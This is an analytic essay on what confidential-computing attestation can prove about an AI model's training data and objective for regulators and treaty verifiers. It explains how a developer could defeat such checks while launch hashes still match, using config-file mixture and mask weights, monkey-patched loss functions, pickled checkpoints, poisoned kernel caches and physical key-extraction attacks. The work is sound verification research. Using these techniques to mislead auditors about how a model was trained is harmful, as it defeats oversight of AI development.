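# What launch-time code measurements can establish about a model's training data and objective

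## Measured launch, training runs and the questions regulators ask

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant party what software it started with. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Cloud companies sell remote attestation to customers who do not want to trust them with sensitive data. Researchers in AI governance have taken it up as a way to provide evidence of how a developer trained an AI model.

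A regulator or treaty partner may want to know which data went into a model, what the training rewarded, and what the developer left out. A fingerprint does not directly establish any of this, because it identifies a string of bytes, not what the bytes mean or what the machine did with them. The difference between "the machine loaded these bytes" and "the developer trained this model on this data for this objective" is called the semantic gap.

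### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-384, the function in Intel's attestation hardware, produces a 48-byte hash whether the input is a one-line script or a ten-terabyte corpus. Anyone can compute it, and there is no known practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Two parties who hold the same hash can therefore treat it as standing for the same file. But the hash doesn't reveal what the file contains, or whether it is similar to another file. Adding one space to the end of a novel produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the original.

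A commitment uses a hash to fix data in advance without revealing it. The developer picks a random string r, computes c = H(r ‖ m) for the data m (the sign ‖ means "joined to"), and publishes c. Later the developer can reveal r and m, and anyone can recompute c. Without r, an outsider could hash a suspected file and see whether the result matched. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, builds a treaty proposal on commitments that a state publishes while it computes and that later show whether it has handed over the true data. A commitment prevents a developer from changing its account afterwards, but not from giving a false account at the start.

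Training corpora hold billions of records, and a verifier will often want to check only one. A Merkle tree makes this cheap. The developer hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single root remains. With four records the root is

H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) ), where hᵢ is the hash of record i.

To show that record 3 belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the record, h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The verifier computes the remaining hashes and compares the final one with the root. The proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a billion records need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The root depends on the order of the records, so multiset hashes, which ignore order, suit data that arrives shuffled.

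### How a confidential virtual machine gets its measurements

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer whose code and memory the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older design, SGX, protects selected parts of a single application. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next server generation and concentrate on TDX, so TDX is a reasonable worked example.

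The hypervisor, the host software that creates virtual machines, first loads the initial pages of memory. TDX treats the hypervisor as untrusted, so a separate Intel component, the TDX module, keeps a running SHA-384 hash of what the hypervisor loads. It adds the address of each page, then the contents in chunks of 256 bytes. Once the hypervisor declares the build complete, the result stays in a register named MRTD, and nobody can add to it for the life of the virtual machine. The module's base specification (Intel, 2025) permits only one omission, which is that the hypervisor may leave out of the hash the contents of a page that the virtual machine's own code will wipe and initialise.

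MRTD covers less than a newcomer might expect. The initial pages contain the virtual firmware, as *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains, and the firmware then loads the operating system, which loads everything else. Those later layers go into four run-time registers, RTMR 0 to 3. They start at zero, and software inside the virtual machine extends them by the rule

RTMR[i] ← SHA384( RTMR[i] ‖ x ), where x is the hash of the new item.

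Nobody can return a register to an earlier value or remove an entry, because each value is computed from the previous one. Extending with a and then b also gives a different result from extending with b and then a. A verifier cannot recover the entries from the final 48 bytes alone, so the machine must also supply a log of them. The verifier replays the log and checks that the result matches the signed value.

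| Field | Who sets it, and when | Usual content |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | TDX module, while the hypervisor builds the virtual machine | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR 0 | Software inside, from boot onwards | Firmware data and configuration |
| RTMR 1 | Software inside, from boot onwards | Operating-system kernel, initial file system, boot parameters |
| RTMR 2 | Software inside, from boot onwards | Applications |
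| RTMR 3 | Software inside, at any time | Reserved |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | Host, at initialisation | Labels for the configuration and the owner |
| REPORTDATA | Software inside, with each request for a report | Any 64 bytes |

According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), kernels from version 6.16 present the registers as files. A program reads a file to get the register's current value and writes 48 bytes to it to extend the register. MRTD appears in the same place as a read-only file. A training program with sufficient privileges could thus record an event in hardware with a single write. Whether it does so, and whether the record is accurate, depends on the program.

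For a remote party to see any of this, software inside the virtual machine must request a report and supply the 64 bytes of REPORTDATA. The processor returns the register values, its firmware version numbers and the 64 bytes, protected by an authentication code that only the same processor can check. A component called the quoting enclave verifies that code and replaces it with a digital signature that anyone can check, producing a quote. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of trust relationships in cloud-hosted confidential machines, the quote comes with certificates showing that a second key on the platform certified the signing key and that Intel certified the second key.

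Besides describing the machine, a quote can carry 64 bytes of other data in its REPORTDATA field. The field usually holds a nonce, a random number from the verifier, but it has room for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash. The hash could be of a public key, a checkpoint or the Merkle root of a dataset. Intel's signature then shows that software in that particular virtual machine supplied the hash, but a verifier has to examine the software to establish that it computed the hash honestly.

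A verifier who receives a quote checks its signature and follows the certificates up to Intel's root. The verifier also checks the firmware versions, since an authentic quote from a processor with a known vulnerability is weak evidence. If the nonce in the quote matches the one the verifier sent, the machine signed the quote after the verifier chose the number, so the quote is not a recording. However, *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture for remote attestation, explains that the nonce doesn't establish how old the signed values are. A machine could have computed its launch hash months before and still sign it today.

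Last, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good hashes of approved software. The comparison can be an exact match or a lookup in a list of accepted versions. The verifier learns about the software only from this step, because a hash doesn't describe the software it was computed from. To connect the hash to what the software does, someone must have read the source code, built it and obtained the same hash.

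None of these checks establishes which computer is at the other end. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested connections, in which a client checks a quote while setting up an encrypted channel. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the quote to the channel, and an attacker could still divert the client to a compromised machine in every case.

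### What determines a trained model

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, and training is a loop that adjusts them. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the model does worse on the batch) and moves every weight in the direction that lowers it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · u( ∇L(θₜ ; Bₜ), sₜ )

Here θₜ is the weights at step t, Bₜ the batch, ∇L the gradient of the loss, ηₜ the step size, u the optimiser's update rule and sₜ the state the optimiser keeps from earlier steps. Everything that affects the final weights either appears in this line or helps produce something that does.

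The batches come from the data, but rarely in raw form. Developers filter documents, remove duplicates and decide how often each source appears, so two runs on the same corpus can train on quite different text. A tokenizer then cuts the text into numbered units. The architecture determines how the weights combine to produce a prediction. Random seeds set the order of the examples and, in a fresh run, the initial weights. Hardware can also affect the result, since processors may round sums differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers.

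In the first and longest stage of training, the loss usually measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A developer can give each token its own weight in the loss. A token with a weight of zero still serves as context, but the model is not trained to predict it. A model described as "trained on this document" may therefore not have been trained to predict every token in it.

If the starting weights θ₀ come from an earlier run, they already reflect everything that shaped the earlier model, and even a perfect record of the new run contains none of that history. A claim about a model's data therefore has to account for every earlier run that contributed to its weights. It also has to account for any model that wrote some of the training text, because that text can carry over what the model learned from documents the new run never uses.

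Later stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, turns each into a reward. The training program's loss function then specifies little of the objective, which depends mostly on the grader and the tasks the developer chose. Much of the training data also does not exist until the run creates it.

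### What the law and treaty proposals require

A prover makes a claim about a training run, and a verifier checks it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, applies these terms to states, which may play both roles at once under an agreement. When a company answers to a regulator, the company is always the prover and the regulator is always the verifier. In ordinary confidential computing, the customer writes the software and worries about the operator of the machine. But a developer who must account for a training run may have written the software, may own the machine and may have a motive to mislead.

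The most detailed legal demands come from the European Union's AI Act. Article 53 obliges providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office (the European Commission's enforcement body for such models) on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, which include "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", the number of data points, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Article 53 also requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training".

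The Commission published a template for that summary in July 2025. Providers use it to describe their public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material they list the top 10 percent of internet domains by volume of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. The list cannot establish that a particular small site is absent from the training data, because most scraped domains do not appear on it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

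California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The statute covers only data and, unlike Annex XI, does not require developers to state what the model optimises for.

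These laws require documentation, but none requires a cryptographic proof, a signed measurement or even a hash of the dataset. Much the same is true of computing power. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU, US and British approaches and found that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A regulator with the Commission's powers can catch a false statement by investigating, and that may well be enough for domestic law, since companies make many other legally binding statements on the same basis.

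Some of the answers also seem hard for a machine to certify. For example, "what the model is designed to optimise for" is partly a question about intention. A verifier may be able to establish the loss function, the grader and the tasks, but must then judge whether they fit the description.

The demand for technical proof comes mostly from proposals for agreements between states that distrust each other, because they cannot rely on a regulator's power to investigate. Harack describes states showing that their civilian computers do civilian work, or that they are not building a forbidden class of system. He also suggests that developers could show that their training data contain no dangerous knowledge. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today, but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Ansari says both TEE-based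 attestation of AI workloads and cryptographic proof of training need further research and development before they can be used in governance.

A treaty verifier also needs to know about work that nobody declared. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1 percent of the capacity goes unreported, the hidden share takes about 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, even if every quote from the other 99 percent is truthful.

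### The assumption of genuine hardware

Every result that relies on attestation hardware assumes that the chip is genuine and that nobody has extracted its signing key. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report with whatever measurements they like, on any computer. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who can certify new keys can do the same, so these results also depend on trusting the chip vendor's certificate authority.

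As of 2026, the assumption is weak against an attacker with physical access to the machine. *πCreds* (2026), itself a proposal that depends on TEEs, acknowledges that attackers can in practice extract attestation keys by tapping the memory connection, and that this voids the guarantee completely. In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small circuit board between processor and memory to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX, as described in *DDRop*. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the board costs under 200 dollars and no simple software patch will fix the weakness. Intel and AMD accepted the findings and replied that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat models.

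Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the root secret behind the signing keys on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. In *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, Khandelwal reports another laboratory attack on AMD machines, Mior, which can fake the signed report if the attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS.

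How much this matters depends on who holds the machine. A cloud customer worried about a curious administrator is still protected, because the administrator would have to get a circuit board past locked cages and cameras. A developer who trains on its own cluster already controls the hypervisor and BIOS and has physical access. The vendors' threat models exclude this situation, which is the one where a regulator or a rival state would most want to rely on a quote. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Ansari would accept hardware that shows signs of tampering, backed by inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under either view, someone other than the prover has to monitor the chips.

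## What a launch measurement proves on its own

To get from a signed hash to a claim about a trained model, a verifier has to establish six things, each of which rests on the one before it:

genuine quote → known image → known source code → understood source code → fixed inputs → resulting model

The hardware supplies the quote and the measurement of the image. People have to supply the reference value, the source code and the reading of it. The inputs and the resulting model usually lie outside the launch hash, because the machine computes it before training begins. (On TDX, "launch hash" here means MRTD together with RTMR 0 to 2.)

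### From a signed hash to code that someone has read

A valid signature shows that a genuine TEE produced the quote, provided that nobody has extracted a signing key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on how current the reference values are. A verifier using an outdated list may still approve an image with a known flaw.

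In *C8s* (2026), a design for running packaged programs on clusters of confidential virtual machines, a single launch digest covers the firmware, the operating-system kernel, the user-space software and the deployed program. Intel and NVIDIA supply reference values for their own components, but the value for the training image comes from whoever built it, often the developer being checked. In that case, a match shows only that the machine started the image the developer named.

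To connect the image to source code, the verifier can compile the source and compare hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because compilers and packaging tools may record the time, the folder name or the order in which they read the files. The developer has to remove these details and specify the exact version of every compiler and library. Otherwise the verifier has to watch the build or trust whoever ran it.

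Some parts of the image have no public source. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work. They found that NVIDIA had published the source of its kernel driver modules but kept most other components closed, including the CUDA runtime, through which programs use the GPU. A verifier can copy a closed file into a rebuilt image and get a matching hash, but must still trust NVIDIA about what the file does.

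Where source code is available, someone has to understand it. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for attesting properties of machine-learning models, in which the verifier combines the launch hash with knowledge of how the code behaves. Because the developer of a training image chooses its settings, a reviewer has to work out what the program can do under every setting, not just the defaults, and with every input it accepts. The reviewer also has to determine whether the program can load more code after it starts.

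The code may have bugs that the reviewer missed. A launch hash covers only the machine's initial state, so it stays the same if someone later exploits a bug to alter the running software. Sadeghi and Stüble pointed this out in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004) and thought that ordinary operating systems were too easy to manipulate for hash attestation to be safe. The problem is worse in training because the developer supplies every dataset and checkpoint and can craft one that triggers a bug, whereas an outside attacker has to find a way to deliver a malicious file.

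### One image, different models

Suppose that a developer builds a confidential virtual machine containing a general-purpose trainer. The build is reproducible, and a competent reviewer has read all the code. After launch, the trainer opens a configuration file on an attached disk. The file gives the location of the data, the share of examples to draw from each source (the mixture weights) and the location of a mask, which assigns a weight to every token. The trainer then minimises

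L(θ) = − Σₛ wₛ · averageₛ [ Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

where wₛ is the mixture weight of source s, mₜ is the mask weight of token t, and p is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that token after the ones before it.

Let the data have two sources, in which the same dangerous question appears equally often. In source 1 the reply is always a refusal, and in source 2 it is always an answer. For simplicity, treat each reply as a single token, and write q for the model's probability of answering. The part of the loss that depends on q is

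− w₁m₁ log(1 − q) − w₂m₂ log q

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of q that minimises the loss:

q = w₂m₂ / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂)

A model with enough capacity and training will approach this value. The developer can therefore choose the model's behaviour by editing the file, as in the three runs below.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch hash | Same | Same | Same |
| Files in the dataset | Same | Same | Same |
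| Mixture weights (refusals, answers) | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| Mask weights (refusals, answers) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Probability of answering at the minimum | 1% | 99% | 0% |

Runs A and B draw different data from the same files. Runs B and C read the same records in the same proportions but minimise different losses, so even a perfect list of the records they read would not distinguish the two runs. The developer could also have run the trainer on another corpus. Unless the trainer rejects negative mask weights, the developer can use them to train the model to avoid chosen tokens.

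Real systems have similar arrangements. Duddu and colleagues put the objective function in a training configuration file, along with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built an attestation system for large generative models on TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The machine measures and launches the image in an offline phase. The request, dataset and configuration arrive later, on a disk that the untrusted host controls. The same image can preprocess data, train, fine-tune or evaluate a model, or hold a chat session, so the launch hash is the same for all of these operations. To show which one ran, the software inside hashes the operation's inputs and outputs as it works and puts the results in REPORTDATA.

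### Building the settings and the data into the image

A developer can close part of the gap by putting the configuration and the dataset's root hash inside the image. The trainer checks each record against the root hash before using it and stops if the check fails. The dataset itself, which may take up many terabytes, can stay on an ordinary disk.

Gramine, which runs unmodified programs inside Intel's SGX enclaves, can include individual files in the launch measurement. As Duddu and colleagues explain, the developer lists "trusted" files in a manifest, and Gramine's tools hash them and add the hashes to the measurement. If the host later swaps one of these files, the check fails when the program tries to read it. The manifest can also list "allowed" files, which the program may read without a check. A developer who listed the training data as allowed would lose this protection, so a reviewer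 has to read the manifest as well as the program.

If their configurations were built into their images, runs A, B and C would have three different launch hashes. A verifier who had the source and a configuration file could rebuild the matching image and infer the mixture weights and the dataset root. The image also needs a hash of the mask, unless the mask is part of the dataset. For example, a trainer might skip any token that has a reserved label in the data. The root would then cover the mask, but a verifier who didn't know the format could overlook the mask. Source review is still necessary, because the trainer could ignore a configuration file in the image.

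TDX also lets the host put a hash of the configuration in the MRCONFIGID field when it creates the virtual machine. The trainer can then refuse to start unless the configuration file on disk matches that hash. This way, the image stays the same from run to run, and the quote still identifies the configuration.

Building everything into the image makes a run less flexible. To lower the learning rate after an instability, or change the data mixture near the end, the developer has to build a new image and restart from a checkpoint. The verifier then has to link several launch hashes into one history and check that each stage began with the weights the previous stage produced. A general list of approved images is also of little use when every run has its own image.

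The launch hash identifies only what the machine was set up to do. It is the same whether the run finished, crashed after an hour or never began. A developer could start the approved image, let it run to the end, and release a model trained somewhere else. To tie particular weights to the run, the software has to hash them when training ends and put that hash in an attestation quote. If training begins from existing weights, the image also has to fix the hash of those weights. Someone still has to inspect the data, because its root hash doesn't show what it contains.

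### What GPU attestation adds

GPUs do most of the arithmetic in training, and they produce their own attestation reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier checks the TDX quote together with the GPU's report. The hardware also encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU. According to Intel, its own service checks the quote, and a separate NVIDIA service compares the GPU's report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

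Gu and colleagues found that the GPU's report contains 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of a component, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. NVIDIA lists what the measurements cover: hardware configuration, firmware, the GPU's states during start-up and operation, and microcode that the driver loads. The verifier checks the measurements and then receives a set of claims. The claims listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements matched, whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was enabled. None of the claims identifies a program that the GPU ran.

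GPU programs are called kernels (unrelated to the operating-system kernel), and separate kernels may multiply matrices, compute the loss and update the weights. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GPU runtime does not check that the kernel it sends is the intended one. A GPU with a flawless attestation report will therefore compute whatever loss the software on the processor specifies. The verifier has to infer which kernels ran from the processor's launch measurement, which is harder if the software compiles kernels after launch.

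In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that verification still passed after they modified the kernel driver. According to the reply, the "driver" measurement, despite its name, covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. The processor's launch measurement therefore has to cover the driver.

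GPU attestation is still valuable for a training claim because, without it, the host could attach a device that returned false results. Chantasantitam and colleagues combine the GPU's evidence with an encrypted session to establish that a genuine confidential GPU served the virtual machine throughout the operation.

### Two proposals from 2004

People complained about the semantic gap before confidential virtual machines existed, and two papers from 2004 proposed ways to attest properties of ordinary software instead of hashes. Bechtold (2005) compared them in *Property-based Remote Attestation* and observed that both proposals were meant to attest a machine without revealing its detailed configuration.

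*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) argues that a signed hash shows which program is running, but that the verifier has to trust the vendor about how the program behaves. It also argues that lists of approved hashes would become unmanageable, because users install patches in different combinations. Twenty independent patches, for example, allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰).

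Their solution was a trusted language virtual machine, like the one that runs Java programs. The verifier checks this virtual machine by its hash in the usual way. The program runs entirely under the virtual machine's control, so the virtual machine can analyse it, monitor its behaviour and enforce rules for the verifier. The verifier can also send its own checking code.

Haldar and colleagues built two prototypes without trusted hardware, so their chain of certificates began at the operating system. One ran a file-sharing program similar to Gnutella. A checker inspected outgoing messages to confirm that each computer gave its true network address and had the files it offered. Exchanging 5,000 messages took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. The other prototype tested volunteers' computers before assigning them work in a search for large prime numbers. Those tests measured speed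 and floating-point accuracy, so they establish that a computer is able to do the assigned calculation but not that it has done it.

Under this scheme, the verifier no longer has to trust the program's vendor but must trust the virtual machine, its standard libraries and all the software beneath it. Code must also be able to check the property, and the paper acknowledged that few existing analyses addressed what a remote party would want to know. The counterpart in training would be a small, carefully reviewed trainer that rejects forbidden settings, such as any mask weight other than 1. Its launch hash could support a claim about the loss even if the verifier never saw the configuration file.

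Sadeghi and Stüble were more concerned with how companies would use attestation. They feared that content providers would accept only mainstream configurations and shut out alternatives such as Linux. Their verifier instead asks whether the machine has a required property P. A trusted third party examines a configuration S₀ in advance and signs a certificate that it has the property:

cert = Sign( sk ; S₀, P ), where sk is the third party's secret key.

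The machine then has to show that its measured configuration matches a certified one. In one variant the security chip makes the comparison, and in another a trusted software service does. In a third, the machine gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a signed measurement and a certificate for the same configuration S₀, so the verifier never learns S₀.

Both the machine's owner and the verifier have to trust the third party to certify only configurations that have the property. The paper didn't specify how the third party would establish this, but it suggested evaluations like those under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) developed the idea further, and *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Sadeghi, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) set out to remove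 the third party.

An auditor could play this role for AI training by reading a developer's confidential code and certifying its launch hash. The regulator would see the certificate but not the code. Since S₀ is the configuration at launch, the auditor could not honestly certify a property that depends on a file read later, unless the trainer rejected every file that would violate the property.

### Which claims the launch hash supports

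The table assumes genuine hardware, a reproducible build and a complete source review. Without the last two, a verifier who recognises the hash knows only that a named image started.

| Claim | Launch hash of a general-purpose trainer | Launch hash with settings and dataset root built in |
|---|---|---|
| This code started | Yes | Yes |
| The run used this dataset | No, because the trainer reads the data path after launch | Partly: the trainer accepts only records under this root, but may not have used them all |
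| The run minimised this loss | Only if no setting, mask or data label can change the loss | Yes, for any training that took place, if the image also fixes the mask |
| The developer applied this filter | Only if the code fixes the filter and its thresholds and no setting can bypass it | Yes for a filter that runs inside the image; no for one applied beforehand |
| Nothing else shaped the released model | No | No, because the hash does not tie the released weights to this run |

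## Code and settings that appear after launch

A training program changes after it starts. Python loads files as it reaches them, a compiler writes GPU programs during the first steps, and engineers edit the settings of a run that may last for months. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExclaveFL* that launch-time attestation is hard to relate to claims about a finished model because it captures only the state at the start of training. A stronger version of the argument is that nobody can close this semantic gap for software that keeps loading and writing code.

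When code arrives after launch, software covered by the launch hash can hash it before using it. Whether that is enough depends on where the new code comes from and whether anyone can tell what it does.

### Python files, settings and saved objects

A Python program is text that an interpreter runs. The interpreter is part of the image, so the launch hash covers it, but the text can come from any disk the interpreter can read. An `import` statement may be in a function that first runs weeks into training. When the statement runs, Python searches a list of folders for the file, and if one of them is on a disk outside the image, whoever controls that disk can decide what the program loads.

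An imported file can also alter code that is already in memory. These two lines replace PyTorch's standard loss function for every later call that goes through its usual name:

    import torch.nn.functional as F
    F.cross_entropy = my_loss

A reviewer who had read the whole trainer would have seen a call to `cross_entropy`, but the trainer would now minimise something else.

A settings file can also determine which code runs. Hydra, a popular configuration tool for Python, lets the file specify which class or function the program calls, so a reviewer has to treat the file almost as a program. Hugging Face's Transformers library has an option, `trust_remote_code`, that lets it download and run Python files stored alongside a model.

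Saved objects are a less obvious source of code. Python's standard format for them, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to any function that Python can import. Opening a checkpoint in this format can therefore run code chosen by whoever made the checkpoint. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites pickle loading as one of the places where widely used machine-learning software has had run-time vulnerabilities. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default rebuilds only tensors and a few simple types. The safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Switching to it takes little work for weights, though the developer may have to convert the saved state of the optimiser and the data loader.

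For ordinary Python files, the simplest remedy is a read-only verified file system. Linux's dm-verity feature hashes the disk's blocks into a Merkle tree and checks each block against the root when a program reads it. If the root is among the boot parameters, it enters RTMR 1, and the launch hash then covers every file on that disk. A file imported in the last week of training is no longer a problem, because the verifier knows its contents even without knowing when Python will load it. The main drawback is that even correcting a typo requires a new image.

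Verifying one disk does not stop the Python interpreter from opening a script on another. Linux can forbid programs on a disk from running, but the interpreter can still read a Python file there as text and execute it. The trainer itself has to import only from the verified disk, reject pickled objects, and accept settings only as plain values for a fixed list of names. A reviewer can check these restrictions in the source code.

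Code could also arrive over the network after launch. A large run can't practically do without a network, because its machines have to exchange gradients and fetch data, but it can allow connections only to attested machines and named storage servers. A malicious record in data from outside could still exploit a bug, though the trainer doesn't need to run records as code.

Some developers will still want to load new code after launch. The trainer can then use the run-time registers, in this order:

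1. Copy the new file into the virtual machine's protected memory.
2. Hash the copy and extend RTMR 3 with the hash.
3. Add the file's name and hash to the log.
4. Run the copy.

The trainer must hash and run the same copy, or the host could swap the file between two reads. Once running, the code cannot remove its own hash from the register, but with enough privileges it can add false entries or load further code without recording it. A verifier who finds an unfamiliar entry can therefore trust the log up to and including that entry, but must obtain and review the code behind it before relying on anything later.

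Extending a register is quick. It takes one call to the TDX module, and Chantasantitam and colleagues measured about 0.02 milliseconds for a similar call that produces a report. Most of the effort goes into review. If a developer loads fifty new files during a run, someone has to read all fifty and work out how each interacts with the code already in memory.

### Kernels that the machine compiles for itself

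GPU kernels look like a harder case, because their machine code may not exist anywhere when the virtual machine starts. Take one operation from the loss function in the previous section, in which the trainer multiplies each token's loss by its mask weight and adds up the results. In PyTorch this is `(mask * loss).sum()`. Normally PyTorch runs ready-made kernels for the multiplication and the sum. If the developer turns on `torch.compile`, PyTorch builds a new kernel instead:

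1. When the function first runs, a component called TorchDynamo reads its Python instructions and records the multiplication and the sum as a graph. It also records conditions for reusing the graph, such as the shapes of the tensors. If a later batch breaks a condition, PyTorch may compile again.
2. AOTAutograd adds the operations that compute the gradients.
3. TorchInductor merges the multiplication and the sum and writes them as a short program in Triton, a language for GPU programming.
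4. Triton's compiler translates the program into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language, and NVIDIA's assembler turns the PTX into machine code for one type of GPU.
5. The driver loads the machine code onto the GPU.

The machine code is new, but it follows from things the verifier can know:

kernel = C( source, compiler, tensor shapes, GPU type, tuning choice )

The launch hash fixes the source and the compiler if both are in the image. The model's settings and the batches determine the shapes, and the GPU's attestation report helps identify the hardware. The tuning choice comes from autotuning, in which the software compiles several versions of a kernel that divide the work differently, times them and keeps the fastest. Timings vary a little, so two identical machines may keep different versions.

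All versions of the kernel are meant to add the same numbers, but perhaps in different orders, which can change the last digits of the result. This matters to a verifier who wants to repeat the calculation exactly. A verifier who only wants to know which loss the trainer minimised does not need the kernel's hash, as long as the compiler, including NVIDIA's closed assembler, is correct.

Compiling a large model can take minutes, so PyTorch and Triton save finished kernels on disk, and PyTorch can also share a cache between machines. The software finds each kernel by a key computed from the source and settings given to the compiler, not from the machine code it produced. Anyone who can write to the cache could therefore store a kernel that ignores the mask under the key of the kernel that applies it. The trainer would then load the wrong kernel without compiling anything, and the trainer's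 source code, compiler and launch hash would all still match what was expected.

A verifier can accept a kernel that the machine compiled from measured source, but has to treat a kernel from an outside cache as unknown code. The trainer can avoid outside caches by starting each time with an empty cache in protected memory, but then has to compile everything again after a restart.

The developer can also compile the kernels ahead of time and put them in the image. The trainer rejects any kernel that isn't in the image, and a verifier with the source can rebuild the kernels and compare them. However, the developer must know every tensor shape and GPU type in advance, because an unexpected shape would stop the run. PyTorch's main tool for ahead-of-time compilation, AOTInductor, is for inference, but training also needs kernels for the gradients and the optimiser.

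An operating system can prevent the main processor from executing memory that a program has just written, but this protection does not cover the GPU. The main processor treats a GPU kernel as ordinary data, which the driver copies to the GPU. The trainer or the driver therefore has to check each kernel before loading it.

### Apple's restrictions on new code

Apple already runs a large AI service, Private Cloud Compute, under strict limits of this kind. Introduced in 2024, it handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a machine can run only code on a list, called the trust cache, that Apple has signed for that machine. A security processor loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the machine is running. The machine also blocks just-in-time compilation on its main processor.

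Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools, so its engineers cannot log in to a misbehaving machine. It also left out general-purpose logging, and only metrics it specified in advance can leave the machine. Apple records the measurements of all the code in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and promises to publish the software images within 90 days. A customer's device sends requests only to machines whose attested measurements match a release in the log.

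In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises the same restrictions on privileged access and the same publication of all binaries, to be phased in over a summer preview. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack that outsiders can inspect. Neither announcement explains how the service restricts the kernels that run on NVIDIA's GPUs.

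Apple restricts settings less tightly than code. The contents page of its security guide, as copied on the website ConductAtlas, lists an appendix on services whose configuration can change at run time. Such changes may be harmless for inference if the code limits what the settings can do. But in training, changing the data mixture or the mask can produce a different model, as the previous section showed.

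Training would differ in other ways too:

- An inference machine applies the same weights to one request after another and can discard each request afterwards, whereas a training run has to carry its changing weights across every restart.
- Apple signs its own list of approved code, and users can rely on the list because Apple also commits to publishing the software. A developer that kept its training code secret would need an independent auditor instead.
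- Engineers responsible for a failing run need to see gradients, losses and examples of the data. Under Apple's rules they would have to specify those measurements in advance or build a new image to get them.

Private Cloud Compute is good evidence that a company can run large models without loading arbitrary code after launch. It is weaker evidence that a company can train them this way, because the people running a training system often need to change it.

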